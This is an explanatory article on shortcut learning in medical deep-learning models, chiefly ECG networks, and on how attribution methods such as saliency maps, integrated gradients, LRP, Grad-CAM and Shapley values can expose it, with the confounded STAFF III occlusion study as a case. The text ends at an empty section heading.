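# Using explanation methods to detect biased behaviour in medical deep-learning models

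## Shortcuts in medical prediction models and why accuracy tests miss them

Deep learning builds a prediction program from examples instead of written rules. In medicine, the examples are recordings or images that clinicians have labelled with a diagnosis. The program, called a model, takes a new recording or image and returns a probability that the patient has the condition. Researchers have built such models for chest X-rays, photographs of skin lesions, eye scans and electrocardiograms (ECGs), which trace the heart's electrical activity.

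A medical prediction model can score well for the wrong reason. If a hospital records most of its heart-attack patients on one machine and everyone else on another, the first machine's electrical noise predicts the label about as well as the heart's signal does, and the model may learn to rely on the noise. Explanation methods are techniques for finding out what a trained model relies on. Some score each part of a recording for its influence on a prediction; others examine the values inside the network, or alter the recording and measure how much the output changes. Researchers use these methods to audit models systematically because the usual accuracy tests often cannot reveal this kind of fault.

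### What an ECG shows and how a network learns from it

A standard ECG uses ten electrodes on the chest and limbs (Hicks, Isaksen and colleagues, *Explaining deep neural networks for knowledge discovery in electrocardiogram analysis*, 2021). The machine combines their signals into twelve views of the heart, called leads, each of which is a voltage that varies over time. Every heartbeat produces the same sequence of waves. The small P wave appears when the upper chambers activate. The sharp, much larger QRS complex appears when the lower chambers activate, and its tall upward spike is the R peak. The trace then stays roughly level during the short ST segment, before the broad T wave appears as the lower chambers recover electrically.

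When a coronary artery blocks, the heart muscle it feeds runs short of blood (ischaemia) and begins to die (infarction). Guidelines rely most on one sign of this, a raised ST segment. *Machine learning for ECG diagnosis and risk stratification of occlusion myocardial infarction* also lists changes in the height, length and shape of the Q wave, R peak, QRS complex and T wave, which differ from lead to lead. A computer receives the ECG as a block of numbers, 36,000 of them for ten seconds of a twelve-lead recording at 300 samples per second.

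A deep network is a chain of layers, each of which computes weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and passes them through a simple nonlinear function. At the end stands a single number *p* between 0 and 1. Training consists of adjusting the weights, by what Brisk, Bond and colleagues (2022), in *WaSP-ECG*, describe as trial and error. The network makes a prediction for a labelled recording, a loss function turns the error into a number, and an optimisation procedure shifts the weights so as to lower that number. Then the cycle repeats. For a yes-or-no diagnosis the usual loss is

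−[*y* log *p* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *p*)],

where *y* is 1 if the label is "infarction" and 0 if it is not. For an ECG with infarction, a prediction of 0.9 costs about 0.11 and a prediction of 0.1 costs about 2.30.

The loss is calculated only from the prediction and the label, so any feature of the recording that helps to predict the label lowers the loss, whether or not it comes from the heart. Most ECG networks are convolutional, meaning that they slide small learned filters along the trace. Brisk and colleagues think the early filters probably learn to deal with drifting baselines and interference from the mains supply, which lets engineers skip much of the traditional cleaning of the signal. But a network that can separate mains interference from a heartbeat can also detect the interference, and if the interference is correlated with the diagnosis, training tends to preserve it as a predictor.

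### How researchers measure performance

To turn the probability into a decision, someone picks a threshold and counts every recording above it as positive. Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Positive predictive value, or just predictive value, is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. Unlike sensitivity and specificity, it depends heavily on how common the condition is. A model with 90% sensitivity and 95% specificity has a predictive value of 67% if one patient in ten has the condition, and 15% if one in a hundred does.

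The F1 score condenses sensitivity and predictive value into one figure:

F1 = 2 × sensitivity × predictive value ÷ (sensitivity + predictive value).

It is high only when both are high. The area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC) needs no threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

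Machine-learning studies report AUROC more often than any other measure. In *Key challenges for delivering clinical impact with artificial intelligence*, Kelly, Karthikesalingam and colleagues (2019) argue that it is not necessarily the best guide to clinical use and that studies should also report predictive values. They also cite a chest X-ray model whose specificity at one fixed threshold ranged from 0.566 to 1.000 across five independent datasets. All these measures compare predictions with labels, so they do not show how the model arrived at a prediction.

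### What counts as a shortcut

A shortcut is a model's learned reliance on a feature that goes with the label in the training data but is not valid evidence of the condition. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) list other names for it: spurious correlations, confounders and "Clever Hans" behaviour, after the horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its questioner. In their experiments, the degree of reliance varied with the strength of the correlation in the training data, so a model can rely partly on the disease and partly on something else.

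Many shortcuts come from equipment. A filter setting, a make of scanner or a source of electrical interference leaves a trace in the recording, and if that trace is more common in one class of patients, it predicts the class. When researchers pool ECG cohorts from several hospitals, the hospital where a recording was made can predict the class in the same way.

Other shortcuts come from what staff do when they already suspect a patient is ill. Kelly and colleagues collect several examples. A skin-cancer model was more likely to call a lesion malignant if the photograph included a ruler, and surgeons' ink marks on the skin raised another model's melanoma scores. "Urgent" labels on scans helped a model detect hip fractures. A pneumonia model learned an association with portable X-ray machines, which hospitals tend to use for patients who are too sick to move. Hicks and colleagues describe a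 chest X-ray network that distinguished lung cancer from pneumonia by image labels identifying the referring department, and failed on images without such labels.

Age, sex and ethnicity can also act as shortcuts, though no one adds them to the recording. Cardiologists find it nearly impossible to tell a patient's sex from an ECG, but Hicks and colleagues trained a network that did so with 89% accuracy. So if women are rarer among the positive cases in a dataset, a network can infer sex from the ECG and use it to predict the diagnosis, even when sex is not an input.

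*Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* describes a model trained to distinguish White patients from others on heart ultrasound. When the sexes were balanced across the two groups, the model barely beat chance, with an AUROC of 0.57. The researchers then made the White patients in the training data increasingly male and the others increasingly female. As this skew neared 100%, the AUROC for race rose towards 0.84, the score a model achieves when trained to predict sex, because the model was in effect predicting sex.

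Some cases are less clear, because whether reliance on a feature is a shortcut depends on what the model has to predict. A pacemaker shows on an ECG as narrow spikes, often followed by a widened QRS complex, and it means that a doctor judged that the patient's heart needed pacing. That may be good evidence for a model that estimates the risk of dying within a year, but it is much weaker evidence for a model that is supposed to detect a fresh infarction. Paced patients may have more infarctions than others in a given dataset, but the spikes do not show that one is happening now. A model that relies on them will raise false alarms in stable patients with pacemakers and may miss infarctions in patients without them.

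Age and sex are also hard to classify as shortcuts, since doctors use both. Guidelines set different ST-elevation thresholds for men and women, so a model that adjusts its reading of the ST segment by sex may be doing what a cardiologist would do. A model that simply raises every man's score is harder to justify if it is meant to detect an event in progress. The "urgent" flag does help predict fractures, because doctors tend to be right when they suspect one, but a model that relies on it repeats the doctor's suspicion as if it were a second opinion. A useful check is whether the feature would still be associated with the condition if the hospital changed its machines or routines, and whether it gives the clinician any new information.

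Relying on a shortcut is different from performing unequally between groups, although people call both "bias". Kelly and colleagues describe skin-lesion models that match dermatologists overall but do worse on darker skin, because the training images came mostly from fair-skinned patients. Such a model may use the right features but have seen too few examples of darker skin, so an explanation that shows no shortcut does not rule out unequal performance. Conversely, a model that relies on a machine's noise can be equally accurate for men and women, and for every ethnic group, if the noise is spread evenly among them. Comparing error rates between groups will not reveal that shortcut. The two problems often occur together, as Müller and Berens note, when the shortcut is itself a trait such as sex.

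### A worked example

Suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 ECGs show infarction. An artefact, such as a hum from the equipment in one room, is present on 90% of the infarction ECGs and 5% of the others, which is 900 recordings with infarction and 450 without. Suppose also that a model responds only to the hum.

| Measure | Test set from the same source | Artefact on a random half of ECGs |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 90% (900 of 1,000) | 50% (500 of 1,000) |
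| Specificity | 95% (8,550 of 9,000) | 50% (4,500 of 9,000) |
| Predictive value | 67% (900 of 1,350) | 10% (500 of 5,000) |
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| AUROC | 0.93 | 0.50 |

The figures in the first column would look respectable in a journal. Researchers normally test models on recordings held back from training to guard against memorisation. This does not help here, because a random split puts the hum in the test set in the same proportions as in the training set. Using ten times as many ECGs from the same hospital would make the figures more precise, but they would still be wrong.

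In the second column, the hum is no longer related to the diagnosis and occurs in half of all recordings at random. The predictive value drops to 10%, which is the base rate, so a flag from the model gives no information about the diagnosis.

A test at another hospital can expose the fault if the artefact follows a different pattern there. If the second hospital also records its heart-attack patients in a room full of humming equipment, the model will pass again. Such tests were rare for a long time. Kelly and colleagues cite a review of 516 studies of AI for medical images, only 6% of which tested their models on outside data. In a well-known later case, the high scores of chest X-ray models for COVID-19 did not carry over to other hospitals.

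Scoring the original test set separately for recordings with and without the hum would expose this model. It flags all 1,350 recordings with the hum and none of the 8,650 without it, so its AUROC within each group is exactly 0.5. But testers could only split the test set this way if they knew about the hum and which recordings had it.

### The coronary occlusion study

A team led by Rob Brisk, a cardiologist in Northern Ireland, encountered this problem with real ECGs. They wanted to detect a blocked coronary artery within about a minute of the blockage, before most human readers could be sure. ST elevation is a specific sign but misses many cases; the team estimated its sensitivity at 40–65%.

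The data came from STAFF III, a collection that a hospital in West Virginia recorded in 1995 and 1996. Its 104 patients were having a planned procedure in which a cardiologist widens a narrowed coronary artery by inflating a small balloon inside it. The inflated balloon blocks the artery completely, so the moment of occlusion is known to the second. The inflations lasted 4 minutes 23 seconds on average (PhysioNet, *STAFF III Database*, 2017). Staff also recorded a resting ECG from each patient beforehand, either in the catheterisation laboratory (where such procedures are done), in what PhysioNet calls a "relaxing room", or in both. *The STAFF III Database*, by Martínez, Pahlm and colleagues, identifies the relaxing room as the patient's room on the ward.

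In *Augmenting expert detection of early coronary artery occlusion from 12 lead electrocardiograms*, Brisk, Bond and colleagues (2019) had 76 patients left after excluding misplaced leads and inflations shorter than 90 seconds. They used only each patient's first inflation and discarded its first minute to give ischaemia time to appear. Their model was a 34-layer convolutional network that had first been trained to detect atrial fibrillation from ECGs. Each input was one second of data from nine leads, or 9,000 numbers. The test set contained two ten-second ECGs per patient, one from before the procedure and one from a minute into the inflation, for a total of 152. The team used five-fold cross-validation, training five versions of the model and testing each on patients excluded from its training data. Three consultant cardiologists with 25 to 38 years of experience read the same 152 ECGs.

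| Reader | Occlusions found (of 76) | False alarms (of 76) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST-elevation criteria | 39 | 4 | 0.66 |
| Cardiologist 1 | 58 | 33 | 0.69 |
| Cardiologist 2 | 59 | 36 | 0.69 |
| Cardiologist 3 | 67 | 35 | 0.75 |
| Model | 66 | 20 | 0.81 |

The model's AUROC was 0.860, and its accuracy was higher than that of the cardiologists' majority verdict, by a margin that was just statistically significant (p = 0.047). Brisk and colleagues concluded that the model was probably finding patterns "too subtle for human detection", and wrote of "super human" performance. They reasoned that since the model could separate the two sets of ECGs, the occlusion set must contain electrical effects of ischaemia. This doesn't follow, because the model could have separated the sets by any difference between them. In the same preprint, they warned of hidden bias in such models and of how hard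 it is to see how the models reach a diagnosis, but they reported no explanation method.

Brisk withdrew the preprint on 18 November 2019, eight months after posting it. The corrected account, *The effect of confounding data features on a deep learning algorithm* (Brisk, Bond and colleagues, February 2021), describes two runs of the experiment. In the first, the control ECGs were recorded in the room where patients rested before going to theatre. In the second, they were recorded in the theatre itself, before the balloon was inflated. F1 was 0.814 in the first run and 0.533 in the second. With equal numbers of positive and negative ECGs, random guessing gives an F1 of about 0.5, and labelling every ECG an occlusion gives 0.67.

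In the first run, every occlusion ECG came from the theatre and every control from outside it, so the room perfectly predicted the label. Cross-validation by patient could not reveal this, because each new patient's recordings differed by room in the same way. The comparison with the cardiologists was also unfair, since they were looking for ischaemia and had no reason to look for traces of the room. Brisk and colleagues call the fault "data leakage", meaning that the input contained information about the label that would not be there in real use.

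An ECG may still hold early signs of occlusion despite the second result. The team say the dataset was too small for the second model to learn anything useful. *A deep learning ECG model for identification and localization* presents a much later model, trained on 540,372 emergency ECGs, that reached an AUROC of at least 0.95 for infarction caused by a blocked artery. Emergency patients have usually had their blockage for longer than a minute, so the tasks differ, but a lack of data is a plausible reason for the second model's failure. Some STAFF III patients also did not have resting ECGs from both rooms, so the two runs may have differed slightly in their patients as well as their controls, but that alone seems unlikely to have reduced the score to chance.

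It is less certain what the model had picked up. In the journal editorial *Artificial intelligence for automated ECG analysis*, de Jaegere (2021) attributes it to background electrical activity in the theatre, such as that from live X-ray equipment, and adds that the study does not specify which confounding variables matter. Electrical noise is the obvious explanation, but a faster pulse in a nervous patient, or electrodes that staff had removed and reattached, would also have made recordings differ between the rooms.

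Comparing against a second set of controls exposed the fault but did not identify its cause. An explanation method could have suggested one. The heart produces almost no voltage between the end of one T wave and the start of the next P wave, so if the model's predictions had depended on that interval, noise would have been the likely cause. The team could then have filtered the recordings and tested again. Explanation methods also don't require a second set of controls, which STAFF III happened to contain but many datasets lack.

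In *WaSP-ECG*, Brisk and colleagues recall making saliency maps, an early kind of attribution map that scores each part of a recording by its influence on the prediction. The maps seemed to show a model using the ST segment to diagnose acute ischaemia, but the group later discovered that it was not. They call this effect "false reassurance". They do not name the model, but the description fits the one from the occlusion study. If it was that model, the maps could have misled them because noise from theatre equipment runs through the whole trace, including the ST segment, where a cardiologist would expect to see evidence of a blocked artery. A map that marks a moment in the recording does not distinguish the shape of the wave from the noise on top of it.

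## How attribution methods score each part of a recording

An attribution method takes a trained model and one recording, and returns a score for each part of that recording. Most methods score every number in the recording separately, which can mean 36,000 scores for one ten-second ECG. Software usually shows the scores as colours over the trace. Maps from different methods look much alike, but their scores measure different things. In *Signal or noise?*, Arends, van Amsterdam and colleagues (2026) sort twelve methods used on ECG networks into those that measure sensitivity to small changes, those that measure contribution relative to a reference recording, and those that use activations, the values that neurons take for a given input.

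In the formulas, *x* = (*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) is the recording, each *x*ᵢ is the voltage in one lead at one moment, and *S*(*x*) is the model's score for the diagnosis. Researchers often take *S* from just before the final step, which converts the score into a probability *p*, because *p* barely changes when it is close to 0 or 1. If that step is the usual logistic function, the gradient of *p* is *p*(1 − *p*) times the gradient of *S*. At *p* = 0.99, that is about a hundredth of the gradient of *S*.

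### Saliency and SmoothGrad

The gradient ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ is the rate at which the score changes when the voltage *x*ᵢ changes and all the others stay fixed. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, used its size to make the saliency map:

*M*ᵢ = |∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ|.

A single backward pass through the network, like those used in training, computes the gradients for all points at once. Simonyan and colleagues reasoned that the network behaves like a linear model very close to *x*, with the gradients as that model's weights. A high score marks a point where a small change would affect the output most.

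A saliency map scores each point in a recording by the absolute value of the gradient, which measures how much the model's output would change if that point changed slightly. This can differ from how much the point contributed to the output. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a model that predicts someone's capital in ten years as 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂, where *x*₁ and *x*₂ are two investments. The gradients are 1.05 and 10, so the next dollar should go into the second investment. But if the person has put $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, the first will provide $105,000 of the final capital and the second $10,000. Taking the absolute value also removes the sign, so the map cannot separate evidence for the diagnosis from evidence against it.

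Gradients also fail when the output has levelled off. Let *f*(*x*) = min(1, *x*), which rises with *x* up to 1 and then stays flat. At *x* = 2 its gradient is 0, although increasing *x* from 0 to 2 has raised the output from 0 to 1. An ECG network could behave the same way if an ST segment were so high that raising it further made no difference to the score. The saliency map would then be blank at the ST segment, even though its elevation decided the prediction.

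Saliency maps tend to be speckled as well. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, changed a photograph by amounts too small to see and found that the gradients for a single pixel swung sharply, while the network went on classifying the picture correctly. Their remedy is to add random noise to the input many times and average the gradient maps:

*M̂*(*x*) = (1/*n*) Σ *M*(*x* + noise),

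where the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, *n* is the number of noisy copies, and *M* is the gradient map, with or without the absolute value. The result measures sensitivity across a neighbourhood of the recording instead of at one exact point.

Smilkov and colleagues, who worked with photographs, recommend a σ of 10–20% of the range between the lowest and highest input values, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. In the Danish population that Hicks and colleagues used to train their networks, the median R peak in one chest lead was about 1.4 millivolts. Noise at 10% of the range would have a standard deviation of at least 0.14 millivolts, which is about the height of many P waves and more than enough to hide a faint hum from equipment. An auditor looking for such a hum would need to add much less noise.

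### Gradient times input and integrated gradients

To measure contribution, the simplest step is to multiply each gradient by the value of the input:

*R*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ × ∂*S*/∂*x*ᵢ.

In a linear model, gradient times input is exactly the term that *x*ᵢ adds to the score, and in the investment example it gives $105,000 and $10,000. It is less dependable in a network. For example, the function *f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) stays at zero until the inputs add up to more than 1. At (1, 1) the output is 1 and both gradients are 1, so gradient times input gives scores of (1, 1), which add up to twice the output.

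Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to fix both this and the flat-gradient problem. The user picks a baseline *x*′, an input that stands for the absence of whatever the model is supposed to detect. The method moves in a straight line from the baseline to the recording, averages the gradient along the way, and multiplies the average by the total change in each input:

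IGᵢ = (*x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*S*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ᵢ dα.

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the recording. Computers replace the integral with an average over a finite number of steps. For the two-input function with baseline (0, 0), four evenly spaced steps at α = 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875 are enough. Both gradients are 0 at the first two steps, where the inputs add up to less than 1, and 1 at the last two. Each gradient averages 0.5, so the scores are (0.5, 0.5). For min(1, *x*) at *x* = 2 with baseline 0, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × 0.5 = 1.

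In both cases the scores add up to *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x*′), the difference between the outputs for the recording and the baseline. Integrated gradients always has this property, called completeness, apart from the error introduced by using a finite number of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found 20 to 300 steps sufficient. Because the scores add up this way, the method divides a change in output among the inputs, and the baseline determines which change. A related method, DeepLIFT, replaces the path with a single step from the baseline at each neuron. Ancona and colleagues found that it is faster and approximates integrated gradients well, except in networks that multiply features together.

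### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, start from the score instead of the gradient. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) treats the score as a quantity called relevance and passes it back from layer to layer until it reaches the input. The central requirement is a conservation rule, under which every layer holds the same total:

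*S*(*x*) = … = Σₖ *R*ₖ⁽ˡ⁺¹⁾ = Σᵢ *R*ᵢ⁽ˡ⁾ = … = Σᵢ *R*ᵢ⁽¹⁾.

A neuron *k* that holds relevance *R*ₖ shares it among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied. If neuron *i* has activation *a*ᵢ and the connection has weight *w*ᵢₖ, neuron *i* receives

*R*ᵢ←ₖ = *R*ₖ × *a*ᵢ*w*ᵢₖ ÷ Σₕ *a*ₕ*w*ₕₖ,

and its own relevance is the sum of what it receives from all the neurons it feeds. In the common ε-rule, a small number ε added to the denominator prevents division by zero. At the end, each voltage has a positive score if it counted towards the diagnosis and a negative score if it counted against it.

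Conservation alone does not determine the scores. Bach and colleagues show this with a rule that conserves relevance but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, so no input can count against it. They define LRP as a set of constraints that many procedures can satisfy, and these procedures can give different scores even for max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1). The formula above gives (0.5, 0.5), because each input supplies half of the total. Ancona and colleagues analyse a version that includes the constant −1 in the denominator. Each input then receives 1 and the constant receives −1, so the scores add up to the output only if the constant's score is included. They prove that this version is identical to gradient times input in any network whose only nonlinear function is ReLU(*z*) = max(0, *z*), the usual choice in ECG networks.

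Sundararajan and colleagues object that LRP can depend on how a network is built, even when two networks give the same output for every input. For example, one network can compute min(1, *x*) as ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(−*x*) − ReLU(*x* − 1) and another as 1 − ReLU(1 − *x*). With constants left out of the denominator, LRP at *x* = 2 gives *x* a relevance of 1 in the first network and 0 in the second, where the only neuron connected to the input outputs 0.

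Medical studies often mix LRP rules within one network. *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* examined models for tissue images. It applied the ε-rule with ε = 1 in the final classification layers and, in the convolutional layers, a rule that handles positive and negative contributions separately. A paper that reports only that it used LRP therefore doesn't give enough detail to reproduce the map.

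### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM uses the activations in the last convolutional layer, where Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, expected to find the best compromise between meaningful features and information about position. In an ECG network, that layer typically holds a set of feature maps, each of which is a series of activations over time showing where one learned pattern occurs. Let *A*ₖ,ₜ be the activation of feature map *k* at time step *t*, out of *T* steps. The method first gives each feature map a weight, the average gradient of the score with respect to its activations:

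αₖ = (1/*T*) Σₜ ∂*S*/∂*A*ₖ,ₜ.

It then adds up the weighted maps and sets negative totals to zero:

*L*ₜ = max(0, Σₖ αₖ*A*ₖ,ₜ).

Suppose there are two feature maps and three time steps. The first map has activations (0, 2, 0) and weight 0.5, and the second has (1, 1, 3) and weight −0.2. The weighted sum is (−0.2, 0.8, −0.6). Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so it returns (0, 0.8, 0). The result highlights the middle of the recording, where a pattern that raises the score occurs, but omits the third step, which held the strongest evidence against the diagnosis.

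Selvaraju and colleagues drop negative values because they want to locate only what supports the chosen class. They also offer a sharper version, Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the coarse map by a fine-grained one from guided backpropagation. Guided backpropagation is a variant of the gradient that discards negative values on the way back through each ReLU.

### Occlusion and Shapley values

Occlusion needs no gradients. It covers part of the input, runs the model again and records how far the score falls:

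*R*ᵢ = *S*(*x*) − *S*(*x* with part *i* replaced).

*Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) introduced this method for photographs. On ECGs, Hicks and colleagues replaced the P wave, QRS complex or T wave with a straight line and measured how much worse their networks performed across a whole dataset. Their network for predicting the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave, had an average error of 3.1 milliseconds with all the waves intact. The error rose to 32 milliseconds without the QRS complex and 47 without the T wave, but only to 3.2 without the P wave. In their network for predicting sex, removing the QRS complex cut accuracy from 89% to 62%.

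The result depends on the size of the covered part. When Ancona and colleagues slid grey patches of different sizes over a photograph, only the larger patches made the main subject stand out. Covering a single sample of an ECG will usually leave the score almost unchanged, because the neighbouring samples carry nearly the same information. The straight line also removes any interference on top of the wave, so a fall in the score does not prove that the model was using the wave.

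For max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) at (1, 1), setting either input to zero costs the entire output of 1. Each input receives full credit because the output needs both. Shapley values, which come from the theory of cooperative games, avoid this double counting. They start from the baseline, switch the inputs to their real values one at a time, and credit each with the change it causes. The Shapley value is the average credit over all possible orders:

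φᵢ = Σ_*Q* [|*Q*|! (*n* − |*Q*| − 1)! ÷ *n*!] × [*S*(*Q* with *i*) − *S*(*Q*)],

where *Q* runs over every set of inputs that leaves out *i*, |*Q*| is its size, and *S*(*Q*) is the score with only the inputs in *Q* switched on. In the two-input example, the first input switched on changes nothing and the second raises the output by 1. Each input comes second in half of the orders, so both get 0.5.

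*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) showed that only one solution in the class of methods it studied has a certain set of desirable properties, and built the SHAP framework on that solution. Calculating SHAP values exactly requires every combination of inputs. Three waves have only eight combinations, but 36,000 separate voltages have 2³⁶⁰⁰⁰, so practical versions such as Shapley sampling and KernelSHAP estimate the values from a random selection, often after grouping neighbouring points into segments. *Shift-Invariant Feature Attribution in the Application of Wireless Electrocardiograms* (Getnet, Tasissa and Dargie, 2026) describes LIME as fitting a simple model, usually linear, to the network's predictions on randomly altered copies of the recording and using the coefficients as scores. All of these methods feed the network mixtures of real and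 replaced signal. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that such mixtures, which are unlike anything in the training data, can produce misleading scores.

### Why correct methods can disagree

The results below are for the two small functions, with a baseline of zero for methods that need one. Grad-CAM is missing because it needs a convolutional layer.

| Method | What the score measures | max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) at (1, 1) | min(1, *x*) at 2 |
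|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | Effect of a tiny change at this point | (1, 1) | 0 |
| SmoothGrad, little noise | Average effect of a tiny change at nearby inputs | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Gradient times input | Contribution if the model were linear | (1, 1) | 0 |
| LRP, constants in denominator | Share of the output passed back through the layers | (1, 1) | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | Share of the change as all inputs rise together | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
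| Shapley values | Average effect of switching this input on | (0.5, 0.5) | 1 |
| Occlusion | Loss when only this input disappears | (1, 1) | 1 |

Occlusion and integrated gradients give different scores for the first function, and both are right. Removing either input lowers the output by 1, and removing both also lowers it by 1. No pair of scores can match both results, because each score would have to be 1 and their sum would also have to be 1. Ancona and colleagues prove that, for the methods they compare, which include gradient times input, integrated gradients and occlusion, the scores add up to the actual drop in output for every possible set of removed inputs only if the model behaves linearly. ECG diagnosis involves many combinations of features whose effects don't simply add up. Arends and colleagues note that ST elevation in leads V2 and V3 can be harmless on its own but points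 to ischaemia when Q waves or opposite changes in other leads accompany it.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values can also give different scores. For the function min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, because it is smaller throughout the path from the baseline and so determines the output, while Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues, who invented integrated gradients, call the preference for one result over the other "somewhat subjective".

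If two maps of the same ECG highlight different waves, that does not by itself show that either is wrong. An auditor first has to decide what question to ask. Occlusion suits testing whether a model could do without the hum from a machine, while methods that divide credit among the inputs are better for examining how the hum and the ST segment together produced a score. However, tests on ECG networks have found that some maps are unfaithful to the model.

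### Choosing a baseline for an ECG

Integrated gradients, DeepLIFT and Shapley values all need a baseline, and occlusion needs a replacement for the signal it removes. These choices can change the scores substantially. For example, integrated gradients for max(0, *x*₁ + *x*₂ − 1) at (1, 1) gives scores of (0.5, 0.5) with baseline (0, 0), but (0, 1) with baseline (1, 0), because the first input then equals its baseline value.

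For photographs, the usual baseline is a black image. The ECG equivalent, still in use, is a flat line at zero. *CardioLoom* (2026), which presents an ECG model for a range of heart conditions, averaged the gradients at 128 points between an all-zero ECG and the real one, then checked that the attributions added up to the difference between the model's scores for the two. This check catches arithmetic errors but cannot detect an unsuitable baseline, because different attributions, such as (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1), can have the same sum.

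A flat line is not a neutral baseline for an ECG, because it looks like a disconnected machine or a stopped heart. A network trained on ordinary patients may give it any score at all. Getnet and colleagues argue that no physiological state produces only zeros, and that cardiologists look for departures from a normal trace, such as a missing P wave or an inverted T wave. A missing P wave is a particular problem because the voltage where it should be is close to zero, so that stretch barely differs from the baseline and receives almost no score. *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution* (2020) describes the same effect in photographs, where a black baseline tends to hide dark objects. In an audit, a flat baseline also lowers the scores of the quiet stretch between heartbeats, where equipment noise is easiest to see.

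Getnet and colleagues use the person's resting ECG instead. Because the two recordings may start at different points in the heartbeat, they slide the resting trace by up to one cycle and keep the position where the sum of the products of the two signals is largest. Without this step, an R peak in one recording could fall on a flat stretch of the other and create a large difference unrelated to the heart's condition. They tested the method on a network that infers physical exertion from an ECG, and found the highest scores at the P and T waves. Because exertion speeds up the heart, a single shift cannot line up every beat, so some of those scores may reflect the remaining mismatch.

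Using a resting ECG as the baseline also changes what an audit can find. If a machine adds a constant voltage to all its recordings and the baseline comes from the same machine, the added voltage cancels in *x*ᵢ − *x*′ᵢ. The voltage then gets no credit in the map, even if the model relies on it. With a flat baseline, the credit would be spread over the whole trace.

Researchers studying brain activity have tried alternatives. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* (2026), a study of depression detection from electrical recordings of the brain (EEGs), ran integrated gradients with both a zero baseline and random noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. Noise avoids the flat line, but as the SmoothTaylor paper points out, it is just as unlike a real input. *Integrated Gradient Correlation* (2024) proposes averaging the results over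 many baselines drawn from the dataset, since resting brain activity is rarely flat. For ECGs, averaging would bring back the alignment problem unless someone first matched the beats. *Compensated Integrated Gradients to Reliably Interpret EEG Classification* (Tachikawa, Kawai and colleagues, 2018) tries to remove the dependence on a baseline by correcting the scores with Shapley sampling. Its proof requires the network to process its input features independently and identically, which poorly describes a model that compares one wave with another.

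There may be no baseline that suits every audit, so it is sensible to compute the map with at least two and to trust mainly the results that appear with every baseline used.

### Leads, time and intervals

Grad-CAM has trouble with ECGs because of how the networks handle time and leads. The network that Arends and colleagues tested halves its time resolution every two layers. After ten layers, one activation stands for 32 samples, or 64 milliseconds at 500 samples per second. A normal QRS complex lasts about 90 milliseconds, so the map may show that something near the complex mattered, but not whether it was the Q wave, the R peak or the start of the ST segment. Software stretches the map to the length of the recording, and the smooth colours make it look more precise than it is.

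Most ECG networks also combine all the leads in their first layer. After that, the feature maps have a time axis but no lead axis, so standard Grad-CAM returns one curve for the whole recording. This is a serious limitation in an audit because a loose electrode may disturb only some leads. Hicks and colleagues adapted the method to make a map for each lead but then averaged the maps, so their figures do not separate the leads either.

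Gradient methods, LRP and occlusion give each lead a separate score, but those scores are hard to interpret because some leads duplicate information in others. Wagner, Mehari and colleagues (2024) point out in *Explaining Deep Learning for ECG Analysis* that only two of the six limb leads are independent, and the machine calculates the other four from them. Lead III, for example, equals lead II minus lead I. One model could read lead III directly and another could subtract lead I from lead II. Their predictions would be identical for every real ECG, but their saliency maps would highlight different leads. Feeding the network only eight leads, as Arends and colleagues did, removes this exact duplication, though neighbouring chest leads still share much of their signal.

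The last difficulty affects every method that scores individual points. Much of what a cardiologist reads from an ECG is a distance between points, such as the length of the QT interval or the spacing of the heartbeats, and no single point contains that distance. When Hicks and colleagues applied Grad-CAM to their interval networks, it mostly highlighted the beginning and end of the interval. This makes sense when the network is known to measure an interval, but in a diagnostic model the same highlighting could have several meanings. Arends and colleagues observe that a highlighted T wave might reflect the QT interval, the height of the wave or its shape. Wagner and colleagues had the same problem with the width of the QRS complex, the main sign of left bundle branch block, a blocked conduction pathway. Their maps gave most weight to lead V1, where cardiologists also look, but did not show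 whether the model was responding to the width.

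## Reading attribution maps, singly and averaged over many patients

An attribution map assigns scores to places in a recording. An auditor has reason to suspect bias when a high-scoring place contains something that is not a sign of disease but could differ between patients with and without the condition. This can be obvious on a chest X-ray, for example when the high-scoring place is a letter printed in the corner. On an ECG, traces of equipment usually overlap the heartbeat, so a single map is rarely as clear.

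### COVID-19 on chest X-rays

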